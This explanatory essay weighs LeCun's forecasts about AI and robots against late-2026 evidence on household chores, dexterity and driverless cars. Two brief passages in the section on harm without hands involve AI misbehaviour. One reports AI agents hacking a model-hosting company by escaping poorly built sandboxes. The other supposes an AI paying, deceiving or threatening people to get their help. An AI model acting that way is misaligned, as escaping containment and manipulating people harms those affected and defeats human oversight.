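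In 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman that researchers needn't worry about high-level reasoning and long-term planning until they could reproduce what cats do. He ranked basic physics number one on the list of problems to solve, and whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals "number 634". He was describing a research agenda rather than making a forecast, but AI has since proved major theorems and has still not matched cats.

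### The object on the pushed table

In the same interview, LeCun said it is completely obvious that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so he predicted that a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this".

He was wrong. Chatbots have been able to answer this question, and variations such as a cup on a tray, for years. Most current models train on images as well as text, so their answers don't show that text was enough. But text-only models were already answering such questions in 2023.

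In 2024 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that LLMs can answer correctly only if they have had the right training data, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*. He could explain the correct answer about the pushed table the same way, and perhaps some text does describe it. But he would then have to give up the premise of his forecast, which was that no such text exists.

LeCun can more plausibly say that describing what will happen to a cup differs from seeing where the cup is, and the vision tests support him. But his 2022 claim was about knowledge, and text turned out to contain more of what babies know than he expected.

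### Harm without hands

Since his 2023 thread to Max Tegmark, LeCun has used the household examples to reassure people. They are weak grounds for reassurance, because many of the harms people worry about don't require a body. A system can break into computers, write malicious software or speed up dangerous research without one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, for being "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

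This defence is better than the dinner-table argument because it addresses what happened, but it is not very reassuring. If the agents are safe only inside well-built sandboxes, and many labs can't build such sandboxes, then the danger is real whether the agents or the labs are to blame. LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" in the 2024 interview because they depend on the right training data. He seems to regard them as faulty tools that could do damage, but not as potential rivals to humanity.

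The state of robotics does matter for one kind of risk. An AI that tried to do without people would need another way to run the power stations, mine the metals and repair the chip factories. Until robots can do that work, it would depend on people. But it could get their help by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and it would need that help only until robots improved.

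## Can machines now clear a table or learn to drive?

LeCun's dinner table is also a factual claim, and home robots have improved a great deal since he started using it in 2023. Whether he is still right depends on what counts as clearing the table. A ten-year-old who does it passes six tests without noticing:

- The dishes end up in the dishwasher.
- It works at a friend's house as well as at home.
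- The child does it zero-shot, with no practice first.
- It takes about as long as it would take an adult.
- Nothing breaks.
- Nobody else is controlling the child's hands.

The last test matters because people operate some home robots remotely.

Someone once offered a bet on dishwashing robots that covered most of this task in terms a judge could apply. The robot had to wash dishes reliably, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet. It had to do this without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the time an average person takes, and without knowing beforehand where the dishes were. No company or laboratory appears to have published a result that meets all these terms.

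### Dishes

A robot has cleared a dinner table. In November 2025 the Californian start-up Sunday released a video of its wheeled robot, Memo, moving the dishes from a dining table into a dishwasher. Sunday's write-up, *ACT-1* (2025), reports 68 manipulations of 21 objects, including wine glasses and ceramic plates, and more than 130 feet of travel. Memo also threw out the food scraps and operated the dishwasher. *Meet Memo, a home robot that can grab wine glasses* (Min, 2025) covered the demonstration that month.

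Sunday then tried Memo in several Airbnb rentals where it had collected no training data. Memo picked up utensils and carried plates to the dishwasher, using a 3D map of each home that the company supplied. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, has complained that outsiders usually can't tell how many tries a demonstration video took or under what conditions, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). His complaint applies to Sunday's own dishwashing video, since the company did not say how many attempts it made or how many succeeded.

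*Introducing Helix 02* shows a humanoid robot made by Figure, another Californian company, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot takes four minutes and performs 61 actions without human help, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. But Figure had trained the system on data from the place where the robot would work, so the kitchen was familiar. Google DeepMind's household demonstrations are also videos. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores* (Park, 2026) describes robots folding laundry and picking up objects of various shapes.

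Research papers give proper counts of successes, but for easier versions of the job. In *RxBrain* (2026), a robot took a plate, a fork and a knife from a rack and laid a place setting, succeeding in 97% of 100 trials. That is roughly table clearing in reverse, with three objects instead of 21. The same system succeeded only 68% of the time at picking up rubbish. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tested a robot controller in a simulated kitchen, where it loaded a dishwasher in 54% of 50 attempts and slid the dishwasher rack in 88% of attempts. Such a gap is typical, because a long chore offers many more chances to fail.

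### Thirty rented homes

In the most informative household test so far, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026 and had its robots tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds, using a new model, Helix 2.5. The test did not include dishes. The company's founder, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video. The numbers here come from 박 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's write-up.

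| Chore | Completed | Success rate | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% | 3 minutes per towel |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% | 1 minute per toy |
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% | |

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. It had collected no data in the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. The test is much better evidence than a video, although Figure ran it itself.

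A robot that finishes the toys 40% of the time can still be good at handling each one. If its chance of success was the same for every toy, it handled each one correctly about 94% of the time. At that rate, it would handle all 21 objects in Sunday's video correctly about a quarter of the time, even if dishes were no harder than toys.

Figure calls its results zero-shot because the model had not been trained on the homes or objects in the test, but Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore on data from elsewhere. The ten-year-old in LeCun's example can do all three chores on request. The time limits are also generous, since few people need three minutes to fold a towel.

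### Why laundry came first

Robots have gone furthest with laundry. In autumn 2026, the company Sunday put its robot Memo in 20 homes it had never seen, where it carried out 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 items of clothing (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). Nobody controlled it remotely for 99.8% of the working time, though this figure doesn't measure how well it folded. In July, the company had separately claimed a folding success rate above 99% in unfamiliar homes (IT之家).

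Speed is still a problem. Sunday says it trains Memo to do most tasks at half a person's natural pace, partly because that feels safer. A chore then takes twice as long as it would take a person, well over the 120% limit in the bet. Even a robot that only folded towels was too slow. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels* that a French start-up, Gobano Robotics, ran one for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. It had a 99.5% success rate but folded only 68% as many towels as a human worker would, so each towel took 147% of the time a person would need.

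Robots learned to handle laundry before dishes, which is surprising. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, says in the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet* that soft, bendable things are especially hard for robots, and that the objects on a dinner table are mostly rigid. Laundry probably came first because a robot can pick up a dropped towel and start again, while a dropped wine glass is likely to break. Dishes also need more precision. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* reports that a dishwasher rack leaves only about a centimetre of room for error.

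Sunday's home trial covered only laundry, so nobody outside the company knows how often Memo can clear a stranger's table without breaking anything.

### Holson's challenges

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots. They ranged in difficulty from opening a door with a round knob to unlocking a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take 12 to 18 months to solve. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag.

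Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Such a big change from someone who works on robots is a reason to be wary of using today's robots to predict what robots won't be able to do in five years.

He also cautioned that the robot might not work if someone moved it to a different table with different lighting and a different sock. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) likewise calls generalization a bigger challenge than dexterity. By then the company had tried the model in a kitchen outside its training data, where it put dishes in the sink, wiped up a spill and closed the cabinets.

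### What language models do for a robot

Physical Intelligence's robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Engineers start with a model pretrained on text and images, and sometimes video, then train it further on recordings of a robot doing tasks, usually with a person controlling it.

Many designs split the work between slow and fast parts. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a summary to the fast part, which adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Helix 02 added a third part that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

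Holson used to doubt that LLMs were much use in robotics. They could list the steps for making tea, but the hard part is picking up the teapot. He changed his mind because pretraining already covers what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it with water, so robot training doesn't have to start from basic geometry. *RxBrain* also supports this view, because its system reached 97% on setting the table without any general pretraining on robot movements.

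This is evidence against the view that the technology behind LLMs can't lead to machines that handle the physical world. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's narrower claim that text alone is not enough, because these models also learn from images and robot data.

Figure's previous model started from a vision-language model, but Helix 2.5 started from random values and learned only from recordings of people doing things, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. In Figure's comparison, Helix 2.5 completed 237 of the 420 trials, while an otherwise identical model that skipped those recordings and had only the training for the three chores completed 35. Figure also says Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as the previous model to reach a similar success rate.

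So a robot can do housework without being built on a language model. It can also learn a lot from records of human activity, as LeCun has said for years. But the test doesn't show that a robot needs his JEPA design, and because Figure tuned each version for a single chore, the robot had little need to understand language.

### Touch, and the physics of a pencil

Rodney Brooks, a longtime roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that all this training uses the wrong data. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and process them. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of the hand captures none of what they sense.

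Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and took four times as long. He thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Holson, who works with Brooks, had similar doubts and expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robot had none. According to Holson, a camera near the robot's fingers shows the rubber tips and the bread squashing, and the model infers the forces from that. Brooks was therefore too pessimistic about what cameras can do. But he may be right about finer work, and Figure seems to agree, since it built fingertip sensors that can detect three grams and uses them for picking out single pills. The match experiment is also consistent with robots succeeding slowly, since the woman did light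 the match.

Goldberg's explanation is that a robot misjudges where an object is, its arm doesn't go exactly where it should, and the object then moves unpredictably. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away from the finger, in a direction that depends on microscopic contacts underneath it. Goldberg says no model could predict this exactly, however good the robot's sensors. People manage by curling their fingers around the pencil so that it can't slip away.

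This is a difficulty for the view that dexterity is mainly a matter of prediction. LeCun can answer that a world model only has to predict that the pencil will stay inside the fingers. But that means a robot with a good enough grip doesn't need to predict all of the physics.

### People operating robots

Some home robots avoid the problem by having a person control them. Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X, has done laundry and other chores while someone in a virtual-reality headset controlled it (DeGeurin). In San Francisco, Tau sends humanoids to clean homes while operators at its headquarters watch through the robots' cameras and steer them. The company is open about this and keeps the price low because it wants the data, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026).

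If a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and hands, the hardware must be good enough for that chore, and the robot lacks only the ability to control it on its own. That supports LeCun, who has always said the missing part is intelligence. It also counts against Brooks for any chore that operators complete with little or no sense of touch, although the operators have a lifetime of experience handling things.

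The argument has limits. A robot that can mop a floor under remote control may still have hands too crude for wine glasses, or be too slow to be worth buying. The argument also doesn't show whether robots need a new kind of architecture or just more training to gain the missing intelligence. Tau is relying on more training. Experts told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that wider use in homes would take years.

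### Learning a chore in an afternoon

Robots now learn some physical tasks in less than 20 hours of practice, which complicates LeCun's claim about learning speed. The standard method, according to Holson (quoted by Brooks), is to record a person steering the robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times and then train a model to copy it. Five hundred repetitions of a 20-second task take less than three hours. Sunday says Memo can also practise new tasks by itself and improve within minutes.

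But the robot learns only a narrow skill in those three hours, whereas a child who has learned to clear one table can clear nearly any table. Holson estimates that each step towards handling new settings takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

Physical Intelligence reports that its later model π0.7 used data from other robots to fold laundry on a type of robot for which it had no folding examples. That is closer to what LeCun means by zero-shot, although the model had trained on plenty of folding.

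Companies are also replacing practice with background knowledge, much as LeCun says the teenager does. Figure collects recordings of everyday human activity through an app, and 腾讯科技 puts the rate at about 35 minutes of activity every second, or 50,400 hours a day. In two days, Figure gathers about as many hours as a 17-year-old has been awake, assuming 16 waking hours a day. Robots may soon need no more practice than a child to learn a new chore, but only after training on recordings of far more human activity than any child has seen.

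### Driving

Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in US cities for years. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-documented service. Its cars are Level 4, limited to areas the company has chosen.

They also appear to be safer than people. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a comparison by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths alone, since Americans average little more than one road death per 100 million miles. But the differences are large and support Wilson's reply to LeCun, at least for these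 cities.

The cars learned slowly. Waymo's project began in 2009, and by early 2020 its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 670,000 hours, or more than 33,000 times the teenager's 20, not counting simulation. Sunday, arguing for a faster way to teach robots, says Tesla took a decade to gather enough data for real progress, even with millions of cars collecting it. No company has shown a car that learned to drive on ordinary roads from 20 hours of practice.

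Part of this gap comes from the standard the cars have to meet. Goldberg points out that a robot that drops 1% of its packages can still be useful in a warehouse, but a small error at the wheel can kill someone. Developers therefore spend most of their effort on rare situations. LeCun's teenager has to meet a much lower standard, because newly qualified teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones and we let them drive anyway. It would be fairer to compare the teenager's 20 hours with the practice a machine needs to drive only as well as a 17-year-old. The machine would probably still need far more than 20 hours, but not 670,000.

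### Claim by claim

| LeCun's claim | Late 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the bar exam | True | GPT-4 passed in 2023, and later models are far stronger |
| No robot can clear a dinner table | Overtaken | Sunday's Memo did it on video in November 2025 |
| No robot clears an unfamiliar table as a ten-year-old does | True, as far as anyone has shown | Sunday tried it in rented homes but gave no success rate, and Memo works at about half human pace |
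| No robot learns a chore as fast as a child | Partly true | A few hours of demonstrations can teach a narrow task, but not one that works in any home |
| There are no domestic robots | Partly true | Memo folds laundry in 20 homes, and a few robots are on sale, but others need remote operators |
| No car learns to drive in 20 hours | True | Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles by early 2020 |
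| There are no Level 5 cars | True | Driverless taxis are Level 4 |
| There are no self-driving cars (the printed version of his February 2026 remarks) | Overtaken | Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several cities |
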